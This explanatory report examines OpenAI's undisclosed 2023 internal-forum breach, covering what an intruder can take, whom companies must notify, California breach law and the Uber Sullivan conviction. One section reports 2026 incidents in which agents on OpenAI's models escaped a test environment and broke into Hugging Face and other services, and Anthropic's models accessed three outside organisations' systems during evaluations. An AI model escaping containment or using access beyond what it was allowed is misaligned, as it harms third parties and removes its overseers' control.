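# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the debate over what AI companies should disclose

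## What counts as a breach at an AI company, and who can be told?

In early 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where employees of OpenAI, the American AI company behind ChatGPT, discussed its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. People have since argued about what an AI company should disclose after such a breach, and to whom.

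In about four months before the breach, OpenAI went from being a research organisation to holding the conversations and payment details of a mass public. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added an arm that could pay investors a limited profit, to raise money. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) set out this history in its judgment on the company's handling of personal data. ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", proved far more popular than the company expected, and gained a paid tier, ChatGPT Plus, on 1 February 2023. GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March. OpenAI had Microsoft's backing, as Benzinga's *ChatGPT's March 20 Outage* noted that month, but was still privately held.

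A breach is unauthorised access to a company's systems or data, whether by an outsider or by an insider who exceeds the access their job allows. An incident is any event that harms or threatens security or safety, including breaches and harmful acts by a company's own AI models.

Valuable knowledge also leaves AI companies without a breach. The policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions two ways this happens in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. One is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model to produce a similar one. The rival may be violating the terms of service, but it queries the model as any customer would. The other is that people often move between companies and take what they know with them.

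### What an intruder can take

GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, a news summary from the week of the New York Times report, divides what AI companies hold into training data, user data and trade secrets. This is a reasonable start, but "trade secrets" covers source code, model weights and algorithmic secrets, and the theft of each has quite different consequences.

Personal data is the most familiar case. A thief with names, email addresses and payment details can attempt fraud or write convincing scam messages, and chat histories may contain things that users have told nobody else. The company cannot retrieve the copies, so a large part of the remedy is warning the victims, who can then cancel a card or distrust an email.

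OpenAI had to do this in March 2023, although the cause was a bug rather than an intruder. When ChatGPT's software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed in a shared connection and could go to the next user who made a request. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. The bug may also have exposed billing details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who used ChatGPT during one nine-hour period.

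Source code is the text of a company's programs, including its products and the pipelines that prepare data and train models. A stolen copy saves a competitor engineering time. It can also lead to another break-in, because the thief can search it for security holes and for access keys that programmers left in the text. The company can fix the holes and replace the keys. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, made similar repairs after an intruder harvested credentials from the company. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the hole, revoked the affected credentials and issued new ones. A company can't undo what a thief has learned about a program's design, but the length of the code offers some protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a custom training pipeline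 can run to tens of thousands of lines, which makes it harder to steal than an idea that fits in a few sentences.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI in 2023, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a finished model is "a large file on a computer". Nearly all the expense lies in producing that file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that a competitor with a stolen copy could reuse it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. Theft could also endanger third parties. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version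 at scale. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in its 2024 report on the subject that an attacker with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

A developer can't undo the theft of a model, because it has no control over a copy on someone else's machines. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close a customer's account or add a filter overnight. Newer models will overtake the stolen one and reduce its commercial value, but the copy will keep every dangerous ability it had when it was stolen.

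The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a theft could have gone unnoticed, unconfirmed or undisclosed, and OpenAI's forum breach stayed out of the public record for more than a year.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND prefer the term "algorithmic insights", in which they include model designs, training methods, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. Such knowledge is very valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

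Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate what a thief could gain with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on, though the theft would not have given them a working model. They would have needed computing power, data and engineers to use the method, but a thief without these could still have sold it to someone better equipped.

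Whether it is worse to lose a model's weights or its training recipe depends on the thief. A criminal group that wants a capable model right away has more use for the weights. A well-funded laboratory, or a state with its own data centres, may prefer the recipe, which it can use to train successive generations of models.

A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts at a May 2025 RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A staff forum is an obvious place to look for such ideas, and an intruder can read one without accessing the weights.

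A company cannot undo this loss either, and it may struggle to measure it, since reading a message removes nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a catalogue of research questions, lists how to limit the spread of leaked algorithmic secrets as an unsolved problem. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some insights give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds them independently or something better replaces them, while others may stay valuable for years. Judging how serious a leak was requires knowing which kind it contained, and outsiders can seldom tell.

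### Who can be told

Disclosure means telling the general public about an incident, while notification means telling a particular party, such as a victim, a regulator or the police. A company can do either without the other, and it has at least seven audiences to consider.

| Recipient | What it can do with the news |
|---|---|
| Staff | Change passwords, watch for further attempts, press managers about security |
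| Board | Question executives, order a review, approve spending |
| Affected customers and partners | Replace cards and keys, check their own systems |
| Police or FBI | Look for the intruder, compare the case with others |
| Regulator | Demand facts, order changes, impose fines where the law allows |
| Other AI companies | Search their own systems for the same intruder or weakness |
| The public | Judge the company, and press lawmakers to act |

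These recipients often do not pass the news on. Employees and directors normally owe the company confidentiality, and the police have their own reasons to keep an investigation quiet. Even a regulator may be unable to share a report with other parts of government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises American state laws that restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of how they use their models internally. Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government is usually best placed to act on threats to national security, and that a report a state agency cannot share does little to help it.

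Telling the police or the FBI about a breach may lead to an arrest, but it can also help with attribution, which means judging who carried out an intrusion and for whom. An AI company has limited evidence for that judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments hold classified intelligence about hackers that developers cannot see. A company that decides by itself that an intruder was a lone individual or a foreign agent has not consulted the party most able to check.

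The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 shows that a company can inform its users and the public and still be accused of failing to inform a regulator. OpenAI took the service offline, contacted the affected users and published a technical account within the week. Italy's data protection authority later alleged that the company had never notified the authority, as Article 33 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires. The authority called the exposure a data breach, a broader use of the word, since nobody had broken in. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma that the authority stepped in after press reports and on 30 March 2023 temporarily banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy.

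In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for this and several other alleged violations. The court annulled the order in March 2026, but only because OpenAI had meanwhile established itself in Ireland, so the case belonged with the Irish regulator. The judges did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), so the allegation about the missing notification remains undecided.

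In early 2023, OpenAI published a detailed account of one incident and kept another inside the company. For each incident, it is more useful to ask which of the seven recipients were told, and when, than to ask whether OpenAI reported it, because the answer depends on the recipient.

### When a company's own models break in elsewhere

In a break-in like the one at OpenAI's forum, the AI company is the victim. Since 2026 there has been a second situation to consider, in which the intruder is the AI company's own AI agent (a model that pursues a goal by taking actions on computers with little supervision).

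On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. It told the public and law enforcement, and promised to contact any affected partners or customers directly once it knew who they were. It did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models, which had got out of a test environment. The incident was a breach in the ordinary sense for Hugging Face, but OpenAI had caused it. OpenAI made a public statement, briefed its Safety and Security Committee, reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of the software its models had exploited, and began notifying the owners of other online services where the models had used exposed credentials.

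Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own records after reading about OpenAI's case and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. It sent notice to all three on 27 July and told the public on 30 July without naming them. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when the public account appeared. OpenAI's public disclosure had thus given another AI company useful notice, but Anthropic's could not notify a victim that did not know the account was about it.

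A company whose models broke into someone else's systems can identify them as responsible from its logs, and its silence may leave a third party at risk, whereas a company that was itself breached may not know who did it or what they took. These differences affect how strong the duty to disclose should be. In both cases, though, the company knows something about a risk to other people that they cannot discover themselves, and it has reasons to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena base the case for mandatory reporting on that gap in knowledge, and they include both model theft and loss of control over a model among the events that companies should have to report even when no harm has followed.

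## What happened at OpenAI in 2023, and how did it become public?

Almost everything outsiders know about the 2023 breach comes from one newspaper article. The New York Times published *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024) on 4 July 2024, and other papers reprinted it at different lengths. The account below comes from a long reprint in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

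Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, including an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technologies, and copied details of how those technologies worked. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its models. In April 2023 executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices. They also told the board of directors. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. In their view the intruder was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no danger to the country's security. OpenAI reported the breach to neither the FBI nor any other law enforcement agency.

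If this is right, the hacker took algorithmic secrets but no personal data or model weights. The Times did not report whether Microsoft, any regulator, or any other AI company heard about the breach.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, gave the first public hint of the breach on a podcast about a month before the Times article. The podcast was apparently his interview with Dwarkesh Patel of 4 June 2024, which SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* quotes. Two people gave the Times the details anonymously because the information was sensitive. Those details had stayed out of the press for more than fourteen months after OpenAI told its whole staff about the breach at the all-hands meeting.

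### How much OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after reporters asked. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of its security and of this incident in particular, and that it had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined. A few days later, a spokesperson told the news site TechRepublic by email that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees so the year before (Jackson, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, 2024).

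Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, also gave the Times an interview. In the remarks the paper quoted, he discussed foreign talent and the company's general investment in security, but not the breach.

| Detail | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a security incident and dealt with it | Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI, by name |
| The board knew before Aschenbrenner joined | Liz Bourgeois, by name |
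| OpenAI told employees in 2023 and fixed the cause | An unnamed OpenAI spokesperson, by email |
| The hacker took design details from a staff forum | Two anonymous people |
| The hacker did not reach the systems that hold and build the models | Two anonymous people |
| Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 | Two anonymous people; OpenAI confirms only the year |
| The hacker took nothing about customers or partners | Two anonymous people, giving the executives' reason for silence |
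| The break-in happened in early 2023 | The Times, without a stated source |
| The hacker was a private individual | The executives' belief, which the Times reports without a stated source |
| OpenAI did not tell the FBI or the police | The Times, without a stated source |

Only the first two rows come from named people. The Times probably got the last three from the same two people, but it doesn't attribute them.

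Two sources are better than one, but the Times describes them only as familiar with the incident and doesn't explain how they knew about it. If they learned about it from executives at the all-hands meeting, they can confirm what OpenAI told its employees, but not whether it was right. A company can establish that somebody read a forum by finding the visit in its logs. Establishing that the same person got no further is harder, because the company needs complete logs for every other system and somebody has to check them. SecurityWeek's writer touched on this difficulty, calling the breach "relatively insignificant" but adding that one must assume it was no worse than OpenAI had told its employees.

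Still, there are decent reasons to believe the Times. OpenAI responded twice without pointing to a mistake in the paper's account, although it had good reason to correct any exaggeration. It did object to Aschenbrenner's description of the incident, but didn't explain what he had got wrong. The Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the article acknowledged and which could have biased its coverage. But the article mentioned early on that the hacker never reached the models, which it probably would not have done if it had been written to damage the company.

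It is therefore safe to treat as fact that the breach happened and that OpenAI's staff and board knew about it in 2023. The reports about the forum and the stolen design details are very likely true. The claims about how far the intrusion went and who was behind it are OpenAI's own conclusions, which reached the public second-hand.

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a shorter reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, omits both Bourgeois's sentence about the incident and the statement that executives told the board. Anyone who read only this version would have seen no confirmation from OpenAI.

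### Mistakes in the retelling

Many other outlets covered the breach within days, but most repeated the Times, so the number of articles doesn't show how well supported the story is. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), for example, carried a summary by Reuters, which had asked OpenAI for comment and received no immediate answer. Jackson's article is an exception because she obtained a new statement.

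The Times dated the break-in to "early last year" and did not report when OpenAI noticed it. It gave April 2023 only as the date of the meeting at which executives told the staff. The most common mistake in other coverage is to put the incident itself in April. *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* (Wodecki, 2024) does this, as do Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets*, Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?* and the Techstrong article *Is OpenAI Truly Safe*. Verdict made a different mistake and wrote that executives became aware of the breach in April.

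The date of the break-in matters for judging how promptly OpenAI told its employees. If the hacker got in during April, the company told them within weeks at most, but if it happened in early January, nearly four months could have passed before the meeting, and the executives may have known for much of that time. A hacker who got in during January or February might also have read staff discussions of GPT-4 before its release in March.

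Other outlets made the breach sound smaller than the evidence supports. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* said that no algorithms are believed to have leaked. That claim is not in the Times report and is hard to reconcile with it, since details about the design of AI technology may well include algorithms. SecurityWeek credited OpenAI with saying that the hacker had not accessed source code, but neither of OpenAI's two statements mentions source code. SecurityWeek's claim resembles the subheading of Metz's Times article, which said the breach exposed discussions "but not the code behind OpenAI's systems". The subheading is slightly stronger than the article's text, which says that the hacker did not get into certain systems. Programmers often paste bits of code into messages, so the hacker could have read some without getting into the place where OpenAI stores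 it.

Some coverage also contained smaller errors. Jackson wrote "hackers", but the Times reported only one. United Nations University's *The Hidden Threat to AI* called the staff forum an "internet forum", which sounds like a public website, and its explanation of how the breach came to light has no basis in the Times report. In Fortune, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) said that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the board a memo about foreign espionage. The Times wrote only that he sent it after the breach, and according to OpenAI, the board already knew about the incident before he arrived.

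### The first reactions

Two days before this news, on 2 July 2024, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Mac computers stored users' conversations as plain text, so anyone who gained access to the computer could read them. Morris explained that users could download the app only from OpenAI's website, so it did not have to meet Apple's security requirements, which would have prevented the problem. Jackson reported that OpenAI released a version that encrypted the chats after the news site The Verge contacted the company.

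The app flaw is not evidence of how the hacker got into the forum, although several articles presented the two stories together as signs of carelessness. The flaw put users' data at risk on their own machines, whereas the hacker took the company's information from its own systems. The cases also differ in a way that matters for disclosure, because an outside engineer could find the flaw by examining a copy of the app and publish his finding without anyone's permission. Nobody outside OpenAI, apart from the hacker, could have discovered the forum breach that way.

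Opinions varied on how serious the breach was. SecurityWeek considered it minor but thought the broader worry about OpenAI's security was justified. *Is OpenAI Truly Safe* drew on a dozen experts and treated the breach as a sign that AI companies are valuable targets for state-backed spies and corporate rivals. It also reported that OpenAI described the breach as minor, though the company's statements to the Times and TechRepublic do not use that word. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Jackson that the incident was probably one of many, because state-backed groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI vendors.

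Some of the commentary focused on data that no one has reported the hacker reached. An extract on OODA Loop from a commentary by the news site TechCrunch, for example, focuses on training data, users' conversations and customer data. All three are worth stealing, and the extract rightly points out that turning raw web text into usable training data takes a huge amount of human labour.

In *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called on Congress to pass mandatory breach notification laws, with penalties for negligent security and regular audits by independent third parties. It also wanted AI companies to tell the public promptly about any breach or vulnerability. This disclosure proposal would have covered the forum breach whether or not the hacker had taken customer data.

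### What remains unknown

The Times did not name the hacker, and OpenAI did not ask any police force to investigate. Neither has explained how the hacker got in. OpenAI's phrase "the underlying issue" suggests a fault that it could repair, which could have been a bug in the forum's software, a badly chosen access setting or a stolen password. The difference matters to other companies. If the hacker exploited a bug in widely used software, everyone else who ran it was also at risk and would have benefited from a warning, whereas a password stolen from one OpenAI employee would have been mostly OpenAI's problem.

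It is also unclear how long the hacker had access and how OpenAI found out. In a single visit, the hacker might have read a few recent threads, but with weeks of access they could have followed a project as it developed and searched the archive for anything promising.

The largest gap in the reporting is what the stolen discussions contained, because the harm depends on it. "Details about the design" of AI technologies could mean a passing remark about a model's size or a full explanation of a training method. The Times did not report which projects the employees were discussing, how many messages the hacker read, or whether OpenAI itself could tell.

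For a Reuters investigation of November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a platform for storing code, and on Slack, a workplace messaging service (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. OpenAI and one of the five said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work, and OpenAI added that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, tightly controlled code repositories.

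This is background to the 2023 breach rather than evidence about it. The Times did not identify the forum's software, so the hacker may not have read the documents that Reuters described. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) cautioned in its summary of the investigation that the employees' accounts do not by themselves show that these weaknesses caused any leak. But the accounts do make it less reassuring that the hacker never entered the systems that hold the models.

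The Times had investigated OpenAI's security again a little earlier, in a report that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It opens with emails in which two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Those warnings came before the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's own models and do not help reconstruct what happened in the forum.

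Nobody has reported what the hacker did with the material. A curious hacker might have kept or deleted it, and one who wanted money might have looked for a buyer, who would have had no reason to announce the purchase. Some of the material had probably lost its value by the time the public heard of the breach, because other researchers quickly find or replace many insights.

OpenAI has not explained how it concluded that the hacker was a private individual. The phrase "no known ties" is consistent with strong evidence, such as a real name or direct contact with the hacker, but also with simply not having found a connection to a government.

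## Why did OpenAI stay silent, and did the law allow it?

OpenAI has never publicly explained why it kept the breach quiet. The only account of its reasons is in the Times article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. According to the article, executives didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign government.

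Presumably the executives didn't tell the public because the hacker took no customer data, and didn't call the FBI because of what they believed about the hacker. The Times didn't explicitly make that second connection, though, and they may have had another reason for not calling the FBI, such as wanting to keep the story from spreading.

### No customer or partner data

This reason rests on a sensible idea. People whose card details leak can cancel the card, but a ChatGPT subscriber can do nothing after learning that a stranger has read staff discussions of model design. Emailing every customer would therefore have worried people without protecting them.

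But outsiders besides customers also have a stake. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the technology the employees were discussing, and other AI companies may have run the same forum software. Lawmakers were also working out how to regulate AI. On 16 May 2023, weeks after the all-hands meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Whether licensed companies can protect their designs from theft matters to that proposal, but the senators had no public information suggesting that OpenAI had recently failed to do so.

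The reported reason also leaves out OpenAI's employees. An internal messaging system contains a lot of information about the people who use it, and nobody has reported whether the hacker took any of it.

"Customers or partners" fairly describes the people a company may be legally obliged to tell, since notification statutes protect individuals such as customers, and contracts protect partners. The executives may have been working out whom they had to tell rather than who had an interest in knowing. A company's lawyers should ask whom it has to tell, but the answer doesn't show that the loss was unimportant to everyone else.

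### The belief that the hacker acted alone

The national-security reasoning depends on two doubtful assumptions: that no government had sent the hacker, and that a hacker without government backing posed no danger to the country.

Governments sometimes hire private individuals to hack for them. In 2017 the US Department of Justice charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over a huge theft of data from Yahoo. According to the charges, the officers had also paid Karim Baratov, a 22-year-old living in Canada, to break into specific people's email accounts. Baratov sold hacking services online, and his lawyers said he hadn't known who the client was. A company that traced an intrusion only as far as Baratov would have found a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

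A hacker who works alone can still sell or give away what he took. The buyer might be a foreign laboratory or a broker who deals with one, and the sale might come months after the theft. So even if OpenAI was right about who the hacker was in April 2023, it would have had little basis for knowing who had the copied messages a year later.

The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge who the hacker was. If the executives didn't tell the FBI because they had concluded that no government was involved, they gave up a chance to have that conclusion checked. Even if they were, say, 90% sure, that left a 10% chance that a foreign state had got into the internal discussions of one of the world's leading AI companies, which is when OpenAI would have needed the most help.

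A company has understandable reasons to dislike reporting a crime to the FBI. Investigators want logs and employees' time, a prosecution can put embarrassing facts on the public record, and the company loses some control over when the story comes out. But these reasons don't make its attribution of the breach any more reliable.

### The case for OpenAI

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that the known loss was limited. The hacker reportedly got no model weights and no customer data, and design details lose value as other researchers catch up. Even a much larger theft might not have endangered the public at the time. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, told the Times in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. If that was true of Anthropic's best technology in 2024, stolen messages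 about OpenAI's models in early 2023 posed little danger. Meta was giving away the designs of some of its models at the time, believing the dangers were slim.

But Amodei was talking about what someone could do with the technology of the day. Her remark doesn't cover the head start that stolen research gives a competitor in building later models.

OpenAI also says that it fixed the cause, which makes a warning less urgent. But a single fix may have left wider problems in place. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

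OpenAI's board also knew about the breach. Its directors ran a non-profit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, so they had more reason than most boards to consider people outside the company. They could have pressed for disclosure, but there is no sign that they did. Nobody has reported what the executives told them. If the directors heard that the hacker was a private individual who had taken no customer information, they were judging the incident on conclusions that no outsider had checked.

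Finally, OpenAI's silence was normal for a private company. Private companies seldom announce a theft of trade secrets unless they are suing somebody or the law requires it, because an announcement can attract more attackers and frighten customers. OpenAI also told its whole staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting, which a company determined to hide it would not have done, since any employee could have gone to a reporter.

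Together, these are decent reasons for not issuing a press release, but much weaker reasons for not calling the FBI. Most of the harm from disclosure comes from publicity, and a company can report a crime without publicising it.

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

By contrast, when ChatGPT had a bug on Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI published a technical account that Friday, as Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data* reported.

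That account was quite candid. OpenAI said the bug had exposed billing details between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. Some subscription emails had gone to the wrong people, and some subscribers who opened their account page might have seen another subscriber's details. The company admitted that its own change to its server had set off the problem, and that some exposure might have happened before 20 March, although it had confirmed no such case. It apologised twice. It had also sent a fix to the volunteers who maintain Redis, the open-source software with the fault, so that other companies using the same code could correct it.

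OpenAI told customers and the public within days when an incident exposed customers' data, but told only insiders when it believed no customer data had been exposed. This difference fits the reason its executives reportedly gave for staying silent about the forum breach.

This may not reflect much of a principle, though, because OpenAI could not have hidden the bug. Users had seen the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories, and a very popular service had gone offline in the middle of a working day. OpenAI could choose how much to explain, and it explained a lot, but it could not realistically have stayed silent, as it could after the forum breach. These two incidents don't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed a theft of customer data that no customer had noticed.

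OpenAI's staff had published a useful account of the bug at most five weeks before the all-hands meeting, so they also knew how to explain a security failure to the public.

### What the law required in April 2023

No general federal law required an American company to tell the public when its secrets were stolen, and hacking victims had no general duty to report the crime to the police. Reporting rules for listed companies and critical infrastructure did not yet apply to OpenAI, although securities fraud law already barred it from misleading its investors. OpenAI could have had a duty to tell anyone about the forum breach only under a state breach-notification law or a contract.

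All fifty states had breach-notification laws by 2023. California's matters most because OpenAI and most of its staff were in San Francisco. *Section 1798.82* of the California Civil Code (2022) applies to businesses that operate in the state and own or license computerised data that includes personal information. A business must notify any California resident whose unencrypted personal information an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired. The same rule covers encrypted information if that person also acquired the key.

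The statute defines personal information more narrowly than everyday usage does. The definition covers a name combined with certain sensitive items, such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or medical information. It also covers a username or email address together with a password that would open an online account, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A discussion of how to train a language model fits neither category, so the theft of algorithmic secrets, however valuable, does not by itself trigger the statute.

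Even the March bug probably fell outside this definition, because the last four digits of a card number do not give access to anyone's account. If so, OpenAI told its users more than California law required. European data protection law defines personal data far more broadly, so the Italian authority could object that OpenAI had not notified it.

The forum breach could still have triggered the California statute if it exposed employees' personal information. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a breach as unauthorised acquisition of data that compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information the business maintains. The hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, of which the forum was only a part. A new employee might have sent a scan of a driver's licence in a message, or somebody might have shared the login to an online service.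 If the hacker copied a message like that, OpenAI had to notify the person concerned.

The statute covers information acquired from OpenAI's data. If the hacker got in with an employee's stolen password, he may have tricked the employee into revealing it or found it in data leaked from another company, and neither would count. For stolen credentials to fall under the statute, he would have needed to find them in the messages themselves or in a store of passwords that OpenAI kept.

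If he did, OpenAI would have had to notify the affected employees "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", as Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes the rule. The notice has to be in writing and include particular details, so telling employees at an all-hands meeting would not have been enough, though nobody outside the company knows whether they also got individual letters or emails. The public would probably have heard nothing. A business must send a copy of its notice to California's attorney general, who publishes such notices, only if it has to notify more than 500 Californians, and OpenAI had only a few hundred employees in early 2023.

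If OpenAI broke a notification law, it was most plausibly by failing to send a form letter to some of its own staff, who already knew about the breach.

Trade secret law did not require OpenAI to report the breach either. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California's equivalent, a company can sue someone who steals its secrets, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the theft, but the owner has no duty to report it. If anything, these laws reward secrecy, because information counts as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. That gave OpenAI a good reason not to publish what the hacker read, but it could still have called the FBI, since a confidential report to investigators doesn't end a trade secret's protection and federal courts can keep trade secrets confidential during a prosecution. The federal act gives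 owners three years from discovering a theft to sue. OpenAI knew about this one by April 2023, so by April 2026 it had probably lost the chance to sue under that act.

A duty to Microsoft is harder to rule out. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to use OpenAI's technology, and such contracts commonly require each side to report security incidents that affect the other's confidential information. The full agreement as it stood in April 2023 is not public. If the executives were right that the hacker took nothing about partners, the usual clause would not have applied, though a broader one covering any compromise of the licensed technology might have. That clause would only have required OpenAI to notify Microsoft privately, and only Microsoft could have complained if OpenAI didn't.

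On the reported facts, OpenAI's silence towards the public and the FBI was very likely lawful (perhaps 95%). Whether OpenAI met all its private duties is less certain, because that depends on an unpublished contract and on messages that no outsider has seen. The answer is most likely to change if those messages contained either sensitive personal information, such as staff credentials, or a customer's details pasted into a discussion. Customer details would matter most, because they would also undermine OpenAI's main reason for silence.

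### When silence becomes a crime

OpenAI's executives made their decision when many security chiefs in Silicon Valley were thinking about the same question. In October 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco had convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over a breach he had concealed. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a fine on 4 May 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's all-hands meeting.

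*United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, the appeal court's opinion by McKeown (2025), describes what Sullivan did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's data security after a breach in 2014. Sullivan joined Uber in 2015, gave the agency's staff a presentation and testified about how Uber encrypted data. In October 2016 hackers got in again by much the same method and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

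Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and a group of colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement relabelled the break-in as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had taken no data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

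The jury convicted Sullivan of two crimes, one of which was obstruction of a federal proceeding. A defendant commits that crime only if an agency has a proceeding under way and the defendant knows about it and intentionally tries to obstruct it for an improper purpose.

The other was misprision of a felony, an old offence of concealing a serious crime that somebody else committed. It looks more worrying for OpenAI because it doesn't depend on any investigation, but silence alone is not enough to commit it. The statute covers someone who knows of a felony, conceals it "and" fails to report it to the authorities as soon as possible. McKeown's summary uses "or" instead, and on that wording a victim who simply kept quiet about a serious hack might be a criminal. Courts, however, have long required some active step to hide the crime, and Sullivan had taken several.

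| | Uber, 2016 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the hackers took | Names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people | Design details from staff discussions |
| Federal investigation at the time | FTC inquiry into Uber's data security | None known |
| Dealings with the hackers | $100,000 and a non-disclosure agreement | None reported |
| Who knew inside the company | Sullivan, some colleagues and the chief executive, but not the general counsel | The whole staff and the board |
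| False statements about the breach | To the FTC and to the new chief executive | None reported |

The differences are large, and nearly all of them favour OpenAI. The cases would be much closer only if OpenAI had talked to the hacker, which is one way to learn that he was a private individual, and then paid him to keep quiet or had him sign something that disguised the theft. The executives involved might then have taken the active step that misprision requires. No report suggests that anything like this happened.

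One of Sullivan's grounds for appeal was that withholding information from an agency is obstruction only if the person had a duty to disclose it, and that the judge should have told the jury so. The appeal court upheld his conviction in March 2025 without deciding whether such a duty is required, because Uber accepted that it had a duty to tell the FTC and the court was sure that any jury that convicted Sullivan must have found that he caused Uber to break it. The court also rejected his claim that the non-disclosure agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. McKeown warned that if companies could grant permission retroactively, hackers could steal data and then demand immunity along with their ransom.

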